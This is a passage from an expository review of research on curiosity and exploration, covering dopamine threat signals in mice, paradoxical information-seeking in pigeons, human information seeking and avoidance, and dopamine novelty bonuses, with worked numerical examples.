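The mice might have been reacting to the object itself or to finding it in a place that used to be empty. To separate these, Akiti and colleagues let nine mice get used to the object beforehand. These mice also began with their tails behind, but soon switched, and they spent more time near the object than nine mice that had never seen it. Surprise seems to have been enough to make both groups careful at first, and novelty then kept the mice that had never seen the object from engaging. The groups were small, but the result is hard to explain with any theory in which novelty only attracts.

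### Dopamine as a threat signal

Akiti and colleagues measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum, the rear part of a brain region that helps to select actions. In 15 mice, dopamine there rose around the moment a mouse turned back from the object. Mice with larger responses spent less time near the object and took longer to expose their tails. The researchers also destroyed the dopamine neurons that supply this area in 17 mice. Those mice still approached cautiously at first, but later exposed their tails more often than 17 mice with intact neurons.

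On their account, this dopamine works like the reward prediction error described earlier, but for threat. A mouse assigns a new object a default level of threat, which is higher for objects that stand out more, for example by being larger or louder. With each visit, the mouse learns to expect this threat a little earlier, just as a light gained value by coming before juice. So its expectation of threat on the way to the object rises over the first visits, even though nothing bad has happened.

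If the mouse keeps visiting, it learns that the object is harmless and the expectation falls again. But if the expectation passes a threshold first, the mouse stays away and can't correct it. On this view, neophobia develops over several visits, and a mouse can become neophobic without being unusually sensitive to novelty.

Later experiments support the link with avoidance. In *Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts* (Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues, 2025), thirsty mice had to cross an arena for water while a "monster", a moving object, charged at them with a loud noise. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum responded to the charge but not to the water, and it responded more to a big monster than to a small one. Mice with stronger responses gave up the water more often.

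Hunger also changes the dopamine signal. In *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling*, Kamath, Lodder and colleagues (2025) found that hungry mice spent more time near a new object than well-fed mice, and more of that time with their tails exposed. Their dopamine response when they retreated started at about the same size but faded faster over repeated visits. When the researchers used light to trigger dopamine release in hungry mice near the object, the mice explored it less. This is good evidence that the dopamine causes avoidance rather than just accompanying it.

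As with the octopuses and their toys, an instrumental account predicts that hunger will increase exploration. But the hungry mice did not approach the object more often. They stayed longer and were less cautious, so hunger may have made them less afraid without making the object more attractive. Kamath and colleagues also suppressed neurons that promote feeding, and those mice approached less often, so the evidence is mixed.

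"Threat signal" may be too narrow a name. Kamath and colleagues saw dopamine rise in the same area when mice picked up familiar chocolate pellets. *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling* (Menegas, Babayan and colleagues, 2017) reports responses there to rewarding and neutral events as well as unpleasant ones. The signal may reflect how much something stands out, which a mouse can use to roughly judge the danger of an unknown object.

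### A model of danger and curiosity

A threat signal can explain why a mouse retreats from a new object, but not why it approaches or comes back. Shen and Dayan (2025), in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, tried to explain the whole pattern with a simulated mouse that uses its beliefs to plan ahead, as in the Bayes-adaptive problems described earlier. At each step the mouse is either at the object or in a safe "nest", which stands for everywhere else. It can visit the object cautiously, with its tail behind, or confidently, with its tail exposed. A confident visit teaches it more about the object but makes it less likely to escape from a predator.

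No predator ever comes, but the mouse doesn't know that. Its hazard, h, is the probability it gives to being detected by a predator, and this grows with each step it spends at the object:

h(t) = h(t − 1) + [1 − h(t − 1)] θ(t)

Here θ(t) is the extra risk from step t. The first step is safe, so the hazard h(1) is 0. If θ is 0.2 for both the second and third steps, the hazard is 0.2 on the second step and 0.36 on the third. Returning to the nest resets the hazard to zero. A mouse that believes this has a reason to leave before the risk gets too high and to come back later.

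Every visit without a predator lowers θ for each step the mouse stayed. Short visits also make longer ones seem safer. If short visits lower θ(2) to 0.05, for example, the hazard on the third step falls to 0.24, even though the mouse has never stayed that long.

How fast the mouse learns depends on how firmly it holds its first belief. Suppose two mice both start with θ(2) = 0.28, but one holds this belief as if it came from one earlier visit and the other as if it came from 100. After ten safe visits, the first mouse's estimate falls to 0.28/11, or about 0.03, and the second's to 28/110, or about 0.25.

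The mouse approaches because of an exploration bonus. Shen and Dayan describe the bonus as a pool, G, which changes at every step spent at the object:

new G = (1 − ω)G + f, up to a maximum of G₀

The mouse collects a reward of ωG on each step at the object. Because ω is larger on confident visits, those visits bring more reward and drain the pool faster. The pool refills by f per step, whether or not the mouse is at the object. Refilling represents forgetting, or the possibility that the object has changed.

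The last part of the model is the mouse's attitude to risk. Some mice may give extra weight to bad outcomes even when they think them unlikely. Shen and Dayan represent this with a number α between 0 and 1. A mouse with α = 1 judges an action by the average of all its possible outcomes, and a mouse with α = 0.5 uses only the average of the worse half.

### How retreat and return follow

Suppose a confident visit has a bonus of 2 and a penalty of 10 if a predator detects the mouse. A cautious visit has a bonus of 1 and a penalty of 3, because the mouse is more likely to escape. The value of a visit is its bonus minus the hazard times the penalty. These bonuses and penalties are invented, but the starting hazard of 0.28 is the average that Shen and Dayan estimated for the second step of a visit by their most timid mice.

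| Hazard | Bonuses | Cautious visit | Confident visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | Full | 0.16 | −0.8 |
| 0.10 | Full | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 0.10 | A quarter of full | −0.05 | −0.5 |

At first, only a cautious visit is worthwhile. Several safe visits lower the mouse's estimate of the hazard, and once it falls below about 0.14, a confident visit is the better choice. The visits also shrink the bonuses. When the bonuses are down to a quarter of their full size, neither kind of visit is worthwhile, so the mouse stays away, even though it now thinks the object is safer than when it first approached. At an estimated hazard of 0.10, a cautious visit becomes worthwhile again once the bonuses recover to more than 30% of their full size.

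A mouse that firmly holds its initial belief about an object's danger may never make a confident visit. At a hazard of 0.28, even a cautious visit is no longer worth the risk once the bonuses drop below 84% of their full size. The mouse then visits rarely and so collects little evidence that the object is safe, a pattern Shen and Dayan call self-censoring.

Akiti and colleagues proposed that a timid mouse stays away because its expectation of threat has risen. In the later account, the expected danger falls from the first safe visit, but the bonus falls faster. Researchers could tell the two accounts apart if they had an independent measure of how much danger a mouse expects just before each visit.

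### What the fit to real mice shows

Shen and Dayan fitted their model to the same 26 mice. They classed 12 as brave because these mice switched to confident visits and later spent less time at the object. Five intermediate mice switched but did not cut down their visits, and nine timid mice never switched. In the fitted model, brave mice had low or flexible beliefs about danger, while timid mice expected long visits to be dangerous and were slow to change their minds. Brave mice with a larger bonus pool continued their frequent visits for longer, and those whose pool refilled faster came back sooner.

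The simulated mice reproduce the retreats, the returns and the differences between groups. This match is limited evidence for the model, because the researchers fitted nine parameters for each mouse to only four or five summary figures, such as when it switched and how long its visits lasted. The model also gets some details wrong. Its visits can only get longer, whereas a few real mice made shorter visits later on.

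This explanation predicts that even the most timid mouse will eventually make confident visits, since no predator ever appears, and that forcing it to stay near the object will speed this up. The experiment was too short to check this.

The comparison with familiar objects is a better test of the bonus. Of the nine mice that already knew the object, eight behaved like brave mice and one like an intermediate mouse. Their behaviour fitted lower expectations of danger and a smaller bonus pool than that of 11 brave mice that met the object for the first time. The bonus should be smaller for a known object because less remains to be learned about it, and the fitting procedure did not force that result. The lower expectations of danger also explain how mice could spend more time with an object that interested them less.

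However, Shen and Dayan assumed the bonus instead of deriving it. A mouse that fully calculated the possible benefits of an unknown object would have a reason to approach it, but modeling that calculation would have taken too much computation, so they used the bonus pool as a stand-in. They intend it to represent an instrumental motive, the hope of finding something useful. A mouse that simply enjoyed inspecting new things would behave the same way, so the model cannot be used to distinguish between the instrumental and intrinsic-reward accounts.

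Fear is similarly ambiguous, because a pessimistic mouse and a risk-averse mouse can make the same choice. In the invented example, a pessimistic mouse with α = 1 that believes the hazard is 0.20 values a cautious visit at 0.4 and a confident one at 0. A risk-averse mouse with α = 0.5 that believes the hazard is only 0.10 assigns the same values, because it considers only the worse half of the outcomes, which doubles the weight of the bad one.

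Shen and Dayan could not separate pessimism from dislike of risk in the real mice either. Differences in belief alone fitted the behaviour as well as the full model did, while differences in α, which sets how much a mouse dislikes risk, did not. The fitted α was also higher for the mice given a familiar object, which would be strange if α were a lasting trait. In principle, experience can separate the two, because pessimism should fade as a mouse learns the true risk, while dislike of risk should remain.

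### Avoidance that prevents learning

People can get stuck like the timid mice. In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, Liquin and Gopnik (2022) showed people 16 blocks, which were black or white and striped or spotted. Some were "zaffs", which made a machine show a happy face. Players could put each block on the machine or put it away. If they put it on the machine, they gained one star for a zaff and lost two for anything else. If they put it away, they lost no stars but didn't learn whether it was a zaff.

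Three of the four kinds of block were zaffs. Suppose the white striped blocks were the exception. Someone who loses stars on one of them may decide that all white blocks are bad, put away the white spotted ones without trying them, and never discover the mistake. This happened to most of the 42 adults. They tried only 59% of the zaffs. In the end, 69% of the adults had a rule based on colour or pattern alone, and only 10% had found the true rule.

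Even a player who cared only about stars should often have taken the risk. There were four white spotted blocks, so a player who tried the first and found a zaff could gain a star from each of the other three. If p is the probability that they are zaffs, trying the first one is worth

p − 2(1 − p) + 3p = 6p − 2

which is positive whenever p is above one third.

The 64 children, aged four to seven, tried 84% of the zaffs, and 70% of the children found the true rule. The comparison with adults favours the children, because Liquin and Gopnik excluded 31 others whose final answers contradicted what they had seen. Liquin and Gopnik therefore ran another experiment with the same rules for both ages, and children again explored and learned more. Both groups expected to lose out by trying the doubtful blocks, but the children were more willing to try them anyway. In another experiment, adults and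 children each learned like the other group when they saw the kind of evidence that group collects. The two groups therefore seem to differ in their willingness to explore, not in their reasoning.

The children's extra knowledge did not earn them more rewards than the adults. In the first two experiments, the children finished with an average of 9.41 stickers and the adults with 9.64 stars. Putting every block on the machine would have earned 8, and a player who knew the true rule from the start would have earned 16. A defender of the instrumental account can reply that childhood exploration brings rewards over a lifetime, not within one game. But the children may also have liked making the machine light up, or minded losing stickers less than the adults minded losing money.

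### Avoiding uncertainty without danger

People can avoid the unknown for reasons other than fear of a bad outcome. In *Human Exploration Strategically Balances Approaching and Avoiding Uncertainty*, Abir, Shadlen and Shohamy had 194 people explore four tables, each with two decks of cards in two colours. On each turn, they chose between two of the tables and turned over one card. After a random number of turns, they had to say which deck at each table had more of a certain colour, earning 25 cents for each correct answer. Turning over a card neither won nor lost them money.

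People usually chose the table they were more uncertain about, as someone trying to learn should. But when they knew almost nothing about either table, they preferred the one they knew better. This reversal happened only when the pair's uncertainty was above 1.28, on a scale that runs up to about 1.39.

This habit slows the intake of information, yet people who did it more strongly did no worse on the test. Abir and colleagues suggest that it saves effort, because it is hard to keep track of several unfamiliar tables at once. People also tended to repeat their last choice, and they decided faster when they did. The evidence on test scores is only a correlation between people. The most uncertain choices tended to come early in a round, but the reversal remained when the researchers controlled for turn number.

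They compare this with rats in an unfamiliar arena, which walk around, then return to where they started and pause. Some of a mouse's retreats from a new object might likewise be breaks from learning rather than escapes from danger. The mice that had lost their threat-related dopamine neurons still approached cautiously and then retreated cautiously, so the signal from those neurons cannot be the only reason mice turn back.

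## Why do animals and people pay for information they cannot use?

A mouse that inspects a new object may learn whether it is dangerous, but animals also work for information they can't use. In 1952 the psychologist L. B. Wyckoff reported an experiment in which pigeons pecked a key that gave food under different rules at different times. Stepping on a pedal turned on a signal showing which rule applied. The pedal changed neither the rule nor the chance of food, but the pigeons stepped on it anyway. Psychologists call such an action an observing response.

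Wyckoff's pigeons only had to take a step to see the signal, and they may have used it to avoid useless pecks. Later experiments required subjects to give up much more for the information.

### Pigeons that gave up most of their food

In 2010 Jessica Stagner and Thomas Zentall gave eight hungry pigeons a choice between two keys. Pecking either key turned on a coloured light for ten seconds, and then the pigeon either got food or did not. The informative key showed one colour 20% of the time, which was always followed by food, and another colour 80% of the time, which never was. The uninformative key also showed one of two colours, but food followed each of them half the time.

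A pigeon that wants food should choose the uninformative key, which gives 2.5 times as much, but by the twelfth session the pigeons chose the informative key 96.9% of the time. They could learn the odds from the 40 trials in each session that offered only one key. When Stagner and Zentall swapped the keys' positions, the pigeons still chose the informative key 87.5% of the time.

In the last stage, food followed both colours on the previously informative key 20% of the time. Each key gave as much food as before, but the colours no longer signalled whether food was coming. The pigeons now chose that key only 12.2% of the time. This shows that they could tell which key gave more food, and that a preference for less likely rewards can't explain their earlier choices.

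Pigeons reliably come to prefer the option with less food. In *Inhibition and paradoxical choice* (2023), every pigeon came to choose it more than 70% of the time. *Gambling-like behavior in pigeons* reports that pigeons earned an average of 51.2 food rewards over five sessions with tempting signals and 91.5 with no signals.

Researchers call this pattern paradoxical choice. *To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) reviews similar experiments with starlings, rats, mice, monkeys and people, all of which tend to prefer the informative option. Pigeons and starlings prefer it even when it yields only a fifth as much reward, but rats stop choosing it when it means giving up a great deal of reward.

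### What could be worth more than the food?

If a food reward counts as 1, the informative key is worth 0.2 and the uninformative key 0.5. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the same values. The colour that signals food becomes valuable, but it appears only one time in five, and the other colour is worth nothing. To explain what the pigeons did, a theory has to add more than 0.3 to the informative key's value or change how the pigeons weigh the signals.

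On the intrinsic-reward account, the addition could be information. Learning the result of a 20% chance provides 0.72 bits on average, so the pigeons would choose as they did if one bit were worth more than about 0.42 of a food reward. But pigeons that choose the uninformative key also learn the result, ten seconds later, when food either comes or doesn't. That result provides a full bit because the odds are even, so the pigeons would have to value getting information early or dislike waiting without it.

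Another explanation is conditioned reinforcement, in which the pigeon is drawn to the good colour because food follows it, and largely ignores the bad one. *Do goldfish like to be informed?* (2025) objects that when animals give up a lot of food, the signals would have to be far more rewarding than food. But this follows only if the pigeon takes into account how rarely the good colour appears. If it instead judges each key by the best colour that key can produce, the informative key is worth 1 and the other 0.5.

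Stagner and Zentall suggested that what matters is the contrast between the news and what the pigeon expected. On the informative key, the good colour raises the chance of food from 20% to 100%, a rise of 0.8. The bad colour lowers it from 20% to 0%, a fall of only 0.2. The bad colour is also four times as common, so on average the rises and falls cancel:

0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0

Contrast can therefore reverse the preference only if good news counts for more than bad. Suppose the pigeon ignores falls in the chance of food and gives rises a weight of 2. The informative key is then worth 0.2 + 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.52. This is slightly more than the uninformative key, which is still worth 0.5 because its colours leave the chance of food at 50%.

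The signal might also let the pigeon enjoy the wait, which economists call anticipatory utility and some psychologists call savouring. This explanation has a similar problem, because a pigeon with an even chance of food can also look forward to it. If the pleasure of each second were proportional to the chance of food, the uninformative key would provide 2.5 times as much pleasure. Savouring can explain the choice only if pigeons enjoy waiting for guaranteed food disproportionately more than waiting for uncertain food.

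There is also an instrumental explanation. Marco Vasconcelos and colleagues, who studied starlings, argued that a wild bird that learns no food is coming can usually leave to look elsewhere. A laboratory bird has to wait, but its preferences were formed in conditions where it could leave.

How well this works depends on how soon a wild bird would find its next opportunity. Suppose it leaves immediately when it sees the bad colour and needs t seconds to find another pair of options. The informative option then takes t + 2 seconds on average and the uninformative one t + 10, so the informative option gives more food per second if

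0.2 / (t + 2) > 0.5 / (t + 10)

This is true only if t is less than about 3.3 seconds. If the search takes longer, the preference makes sense only if the bird also ignores the search time. According to Ajuwon and colleagues, the original version of the starling model also failed to explain why rats stop seeking information when getting it requires a large sacrifice.

A related idea is that the signals save effort or help animals prepare for food, for example by letting them rest when none is coming. Ajuwon and colleagues consider this less plausible when animals give up a lot of food for the signals, since the benefits of preparing are probably small.

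### Does preference follow uncertainty?

If pigeons choose the informative key to reduce uncertainty, their preference should be strongest when the chance of food is 50%, because a signal then provides the most information. The table compares this prediction with two simple rules. The contrast rule raises a key's score by 0.6 times the increase in the chance of food that good news brings, however rare the good news is. The best-signal rule scores each key by the most promising colour it can show. The last two columns list the informative key's score first.

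| Food, informative key | Food, other key | Choice of informative key | Early information in bits | Contrast rule | Best-signal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 97% | 0.72 | 0.68 and 0.50 | 1 and 0.50 |
| 50% | 75% | 69% | 1.00 | 0.80 and 0.75 | 1 and 0.75 |
| 12.5% | 12.5% | 98% | 0.54 | 0.65 and 0.13 | 1 and 0.13 |
| 87.5% | 87.5% | 68% | 0.54 | 0.95 and 0.88 | 1 and 0.88 |
| 50% | 100% | No preference for the sure food | 1.00 | 0.80 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

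The two rows in which both keys give the same amount of food are the hardest to explain by uncertainty. The signals provide 0.54 bits of information in each row, but the pigeons' preference was much stronger when food was rare. Uncertainty may still have some effect, since Ajuwon and colleagues cite another experiment in which pigeons' preference increased with uncertainty.

The best-signal rule has no adjustable number and fits all five rows. The 0.6 in the contrast rule was chosen to fit the first four rows, and the rule still wrongly predicts that pigeons will prefer guaranteed food. The version of the contrast rule that accounts for frequency does worse. With a weight of 2, it gives the informative key a lead of only 0.02 in the first row and 0.25 in the second, although the pigeons' preference was stronger in the first.

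Smith, Bailey and colleagues (2016), in *Suboptimal Choice in Pigeons*, directly tested whether the frequency of a signal that guarantees food affects pigeons' choices. One option sometimes led to this signal and otherwise to a blackout with no food. The other always led to a signal that meant a 50% chance of food. The pigeons still strongly preferred the first option when the experimenters reduced the frequency of its food signal from 50% to 25% and then to 12.5%.

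People don't seem to follow the pigeons' rule in such tasks. In *Human Choice Predicted by Obtained Reinforcers, Not by Reinforcement Predictors*, adults' choices depended more on how much reward they had received than on signals that predicted it. This difference is a reason to be cautious about Stagner and Zentall's comparison of their pigeons to people who buy lottery tickets.

Even animals may not choose the signal they approach most vigorously. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (2026) reports that animals often approach a signal more vigorously when food follows it only half the time than when food always follows. If vigorous approach measured how rewarding a signal was, pigeons should have favoured the uninformative key's colours.

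Sights and sounds can also influence choices without giving useful advance notice. In *Audiovisual cues must be predictable and win-paired to drive risky choice* (2026), rats gambled for sugar pellets. Lights and sounds led them to choose riskier options only when the cues were predictable and accompanied wins. This supports the idea that rewards make the signals that accompany them attractive, an explanation that doesn't require a desire for information.

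### Do animals want bad news too?

An animal that wants to reduce uncertainty should be equally interested in signals for "food" and "no food" if both resolve the same uncertainty. But pigeons generally don't work for signals that indicate only bad outcomes. This is good evidence that they are attracted to good news and not to information in general.

Ajuwon and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats preferred the informative option even though no distinct signal announced food. A defender of conditioned reinforcement can reply that silence itself became a sign of food, because it meant that the signal for no food had not come. The experiment makes attraction to an obvious food signal less plausible as an explanation, but it doesn't rule out a learned attraction to a subtler one.

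The goldfish in the experiment mentioned earlier learned how the options worked but did not prefer the informative one. Fish also learn to associate signals with food, so this result suggests that ordinary conditioning may not be enough to produce the preference. But this was only one experiment with one species, and the goldfish may have learned about the signals without finding them very attractive.

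The best evidence for valuing information itself comes from people and macaques. Both want advance information more when the outcome is more uncertain. Macaques also look for information about what they would have got from an option they did not choose, and this information can't be a signal for food on its way. Neurons that respond to advance information provide further evidence, though interpreting them is a separate problem.

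Monkeys, starlings and people all value information more when it comes earlier. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't predict this. An earlier signal is worth less when it appears, because the food is further off in time, but the animal also waits less time for the signal, and the two effects cancel. A dislike of uncertainty does predict the preference, because early information shortens the unpleasant period of not knowing. Savouring predicts it too, because early good news leaves more time to enjoy looking forward to the reward.

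These two explanations make different predictions when something bad is coming. Someone who savours good news should dread bad news and want it late, while someone who dislikes uncertainty should still want it early. In an older experiment, rats sought information about upcoming electric shocks. This is evidence against savouring as a complete explanation, but the rats may have used the warning to brace themselves.

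A desire to reduce uncertainty and an attraction to learned signals can occur together, as they did in the monkeys that looked at cues about juice. Ajuwon and colleagues report that the results from rats are compatible with this too.

### Pens that might give a shock

People sometimes seek information they expect to be unpleasant. *The Pandora Effect* (Hsee and Ruan, 2016) describes an experiment in which students waiting for a study to begin could pass the time by clicking pens supposedly left over from an earlier experiment. Some pens gave an electric shock. For one group, red stickers marked the five pens that would shock and green stickers marked the five that wouldn't. For the other group, all ten pens had yellow stickers, so the students couldn't tell which ones would shock them.

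The Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes* reports that students in one group clicked about five yellow pens, while those in the other group clicked about two red pens and one green pen. Students also clicked more of the uncertain pens when they had all three colours.

Uncertainty made people click more, but the first experiment doesn't show that it made them accept much more pain. Scientific American's *Curiosity Is Not Intrinsically Good* reports that half of the yellow pens were live. If so, five clicks would give about 2.5 shocks on average, compared with about two for the students who knew what each pen did.

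The students' use of the red pens is also hard to explain as an attempt to find out which pens would shock. They may have wondered what the shock felt like, or they may have been bored. *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (2022) helps to separate these possibilities. In its experiment, people sat alone with their thoughts and could give themselves several types of shock, including strong shocks and shocks of random strength. Most tried every type, and many later said they had been curious, for example about how two of the shocks differed.

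Fewer people shocked themselves in a second study, in which they had felt each type of shock before the thinking period began. Boredom alone would not predict this drop, since sitting alone was presumably just as dull. But these were separate studies, so the comparison is not conclusive. People also showed no clear preference for the random shocks, though they should have if they were mainly seeking uncertainty.

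### Risking a shock to learn a magic trick

Clicking a pen reveals whether it gives a shock, but any shock comes at the same moment. Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020), in *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, separated the information from the pain. They showed people short videos of magic tricks and asked how curious they were about the solution. A wheel then showed the chance of winning a gamble, which ranged from one in six to five in six. Winning improved a person's chance of seeing the solution after the experiment, and losing meant they should expect more electric shock. On other trials, people who had gone at least two hours without eating could gamble for food.

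The 32 participants in the first experiment gambled more when they were more curious and less when a shock was more likely. In the statistical model, one more unit of curiosity multiplied the odds of accepting a gamble by about 3.2, almost the same as the 3.1 for one more unit of desire for a food. Someone with a 50% chance of accepting would accept about 76% of the time after a one-unit rise in either.

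To test whether curiosity made people too optimistic about the wheel, Lau and colleagues asked another 29 people to estimate their chance of winning on each trial. Curiosity still predicted whether they gambled, but there was no evidence that it affected their estimates. Curiosity was also linked to gambling when the researchers replaced the magic tricks with trivia questions, although in those later experiments the desire for food had a stronger effect than curiosity.

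Boredom is a poor explanation because it might make a person accept more gambles overall, but it wouldn't explain why the same person took more risks for the tricks that made them most curious. The experiment is also a good test of the intrinsic-reward account, because people weighed information against possible harm much as they weighed food against it.

However, the threatened harm was mild. The researchers set the shock at a level each person found uncomfortable but not painful, and they never delivered it, although most participants in the later experiments said they had expected a shock. The information may also have been more useful to people than the colours were to the pigeons, since people can entertain their friends with the secret of a magic trick.

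### Information that people regret

People might also seek unpleasant information because they wrongly expect to enjoy it. In Lau, Sakaki and colleagues' *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking* (2026), people played a game where they chose how many times to pump up a balloon. More pumps earned more points, but a burst balloon earned nothing. After each trial, they could wait up to six extra seconds to see how many pumps the balloon could have taken.

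If the balloon had survived, the answer was almost always bad news, because it showed that the player could have earned more. Players still asked for it on 52% of these trials, compared with 40% of the trials on which the balloon burst. On a scale from −10 to 10, their mood fell by an average of 0.42 after they looked and rose by an average of 0.47 when they chose not to. Players felt worse the more points they had missed, but only when they had seen the answer. This is good evidence that the answer itself lowered their mood, although some of the difference could reflect the situations in which they chose to look.

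Players probably didn't just keep misjudging how they would feel, since each had more than 70 chances to learn. They might have wanted the answer without liking it, as the earlier distinction between wanting and liking allows. Both shock experiments are compatible with this.

Another possibility is that the players thought the information was useful. Each balloon's limit was random, so the last one revealed nothing about the next. But after learning that they had missed a lot of points, players tended to pump more on the following trial. They also asked for the answer more often when each pump was worth more. Lau, Sakaki and colleagues suggest that the players may have wanted to check whether their choice had been reasonable. Participants can believe that information is useful even when it isn't, so the instrumental account may explain part of this behaviour.

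Uncertainty explained surprisingly little of how often players checked a balloon's limit after a win. Players know less about the limit when the balloon has survived two pumps than when it has survived ten, but the number of pumps did not predict how often they checked.

### Declining to know

People also refuse information, even when it is free or could help them. For example, someone who might have inherited a serious disease may decline a genetic test. If people valued only information gain, they would have no reason to refuse, because information gain is never negative.

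In *Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, Golman and colleagues propose that people look for answers to questions they enjoy thinking about, and avoid answers to those they don't, because learning something for certain makes them pay more attention to it than suspecting it does.

Suppose that thinking about good health is worth 1, thinking about the disease is worth −1, and a test result doubles both values. If someone believes they have an 80% chance of being healthy, their thoughts are worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 now and 1.2 on average after the test. If they believe the chance is only 20%, the values are −0.6 and −1.2. The first person gains 0.6 by taking the test and the second loses 0.6, although both would get 0.72 bits of information. If the result could also lead to treatment with an average benefit of 0.5, the second person would still decline the test.

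Reward-based approach and avoidance therefore predicts information avoidance better than curiosity does, as long as "reward" includes how people expect to feel. But if only expected feelings mattered, people in the balloon game would have looked less often when the news was likely to disappoint them, and they looked more often. Golman and colleagues treat curiosity as a separate motive, which allows for both results.

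Researchers could avoid merely redescribing these choices by measuring curiosity and feelings about the answer separately. To do this, they could keep the uncertainty the same and change only which answer is likely. Suppose a person would pay $1 for an answer that is probably good, but would pay $0.20 to avoid one that is probably bad. If curiosity adds the same amount in both cases, and feelings add as much for the good answer as they subtract for the bad one, then curiosity is worth $0.40 and feelings are worth $0.60. The person should then pay $0.40 for an equally uncertain answer that they have no feelings about.

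Hsee and Ruan found some evidence that how people expect to feel can stop them from acting on their curiosity, but only if they think about it first. In one of their studies, people could click on obscured pictures to reveal unpleasant insects. Those who first had to predict how they would feel revealed fewer pictures and ended up happier. This may partly explain why people decline genetic tests but click pens that might shock them. Someone considering a test usually has time to imagine the result, whereas a student can click a pen before thinking about how it will feel.

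## Does the brain treat novelty and information as rewards?

Monkeys and people will give something up to get information they can't use, much as they will for food, but the brain could handle the two differently. To find out, neuroscientists have mostly studied dopamine neurons, because the activity of many of them resembles a reward prediction error. While a monkey is learning that a sound comes before juice, these neurons fire a burst when the juice arrives. Once the monkey expects the juice, they fire at the sound and barely respond to the juice. If the expected juice doesn't come, their firing falls below its usual rate.

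If the brain treats novelty as a reward, an unexpected new picture should also cause a burst, and with training the burst should move to the cue that predicts the picture. The same should be true of information.

### Two kinds of dopamine bonus

Dopamine neurons do respond to new things, even ones that predict no reward. In one experiment, a cat heard an unfamiliar tone, and a dopamine neuron fired a burst and then fell briefly below its usual rate. It continued to do this over many repetitions. Kakade and Dayan (2002), in *Dopamine*, proposed that the brain adds a bonus for novelty to the usual equation. Without the discount factor, the error becomes

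δ = r + n + V(s′) − V(s)

where n is large for a new state and shrinks as the state becomes familiar. This n is an intrinsic reward like those that programmers give to artificial agents.

Kakade and Dayan also described a second bonus that would produce a similar burst. In this version, the brain adds nothing to the reward but gives new things a higher estimated value, as if they might turn out to be useful. If φ(s) is the extra value of a state, the error is

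δ = r + φ(s′) − φ(s) + V(s′) − V(s)

Suppose φ is 1 for an unfamiliar tone and 0 for silence. The first time the agent hears the tone, the error is +1 when it starts and −1 when it stops, so the bonus cancels out. With the first bonus, by contrast, the agent keeps the reward of n even if nothing follows the tone.

The intrinsic-reward account needs the first bonus, a reward for novelty itself. The second, a hopeful estimate of what the tone might bring, suits the instrumental account. The cat's neuron showed the fall in activity that a hopeful estimate predicts, but a reward for novelty can also produce a fall if it lasts for more than a moment and the brain learns to expect it. The two should be easiest to distinguish the first time the tone is played, when only the hopeful estimate produces a fall, but Kakade and Dayan could not tell from the recordings how the neuron's early responses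 had developed.

### New pictures in the brain scanner

Wittmann, Bunzeck and colleagues (2007), in *Anticipation of novelty recruits reward system and hippocampus while promoting recollection*, tested whether the brain's response to novelty shifts to a cue that predicts it. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Fifteen adults saw a coloured square that predicted, with 75% accuracy, whether the next landscape would be new or familiar. The part of the midbrain that contains many dopamine neurons was more active after squares that predicted new pictures than after those that predicted familiar ones. It was also more active when a new picture was unexpected than when the square had predicted it. Dopamine neurons show both of these patterns with juice rewards.

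However, the participants never chose between the squares, so we don't know whether they wanted to see new pictures. They also took longer to identify new pictures than familiar ones, so they may just have taken the square as a sign that a harder judgement was coming. The activity may also prepare the brain to store a memory. In a separate memory experiment with 12 people, new pictures were more likely to leave a specific memory, rather than a vague sense of familiarity, when the square had signalled that they were coming.

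Wittmann, Daw and colleagues (2008), in *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, linked a similar signal to people's choices. Fifteen adults in a scanner repeatedly chose among four postcard pictures, each with its own fixed chance of paying £1. Occasionally, another picture replaced one of the four. The participants had seen half of the pictures before the game but had not learned what they paid, so when a picture entered the game, they could not infer its value from its novelty.

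People still slightly favoured the unfamiliar pictures. In the model that best fitted their choices, they began by expecting £0.41 from an unfamiliar picture and £0.37 from a familiar one. They took home only a fifth of their winnings, so this 4p novelty bonus was worth less than a penny to them. Activity in the ventral striatum, which receives signals from dopamine neurons, followed both the ordinary prediction error and the part of the error due to the bonus. People whose choices showed a larger bonus also had a stronger bonus signal there.

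The model adds the 4 pence bonus to the initial estimate of what a picture will pay, not to the reward for choosing it, and the estimate falls if the picture then fails to pay. So although the study presents the bonus as a way of treating novelty as rewarding, it is the hopeful estimate that Kakade and Dayan described. This is a sensible shortcut, because unfamiliar things usually are more uncertain outside the laboratory. The experiment is good evidence that novelty affects what people expect to gain, but weaker evidence that they value novelty itself. To separate the two, an experimenter could tell people exactly what each picture pays. They would then have no reason to be hopeful about an unfamiliar picture, but people who value novelty itself would still prefer it.

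### Dopamine neurons and advance information

Recordings from single neurons provide better evidence than fMRI that information is a reward. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, gave macaques varying amounts of water, and the monkeys chose to find out early how much was coming. The dopamine neurons that signalled the expected amount of water also signalled that information was coming. fMRI cannot show that the same neurons signal both, because each measurement combines the activity of a great many neurons.

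*The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* describes a version of the task with three targets. After the first target, a cue always revealed whether the reward would be large or small. After the second, it did so half the time, and after the third, it never did. The monkeys strongly preferred the first target to the second, and preferred the second to the third.

The second target lets experimenters surprise a monkey with information, as they might with juice. If an informative cue counts as 1 and an uninformative one as 0, a monkey that picks the second target expects 0.5. An informative cue then produces a prediction error of +0.5, and an uninformative one produces an error of −0.5. After the first target, the same informative cue produces no error, because the monkey was sure to get it. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka found a difference of this kind in the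 lateral habenula, a small region that inhibits dopamine neurons. Neurons there responded differently to the same cue depending on which target the monkey had chosen, even though the cue predicted the same reward.

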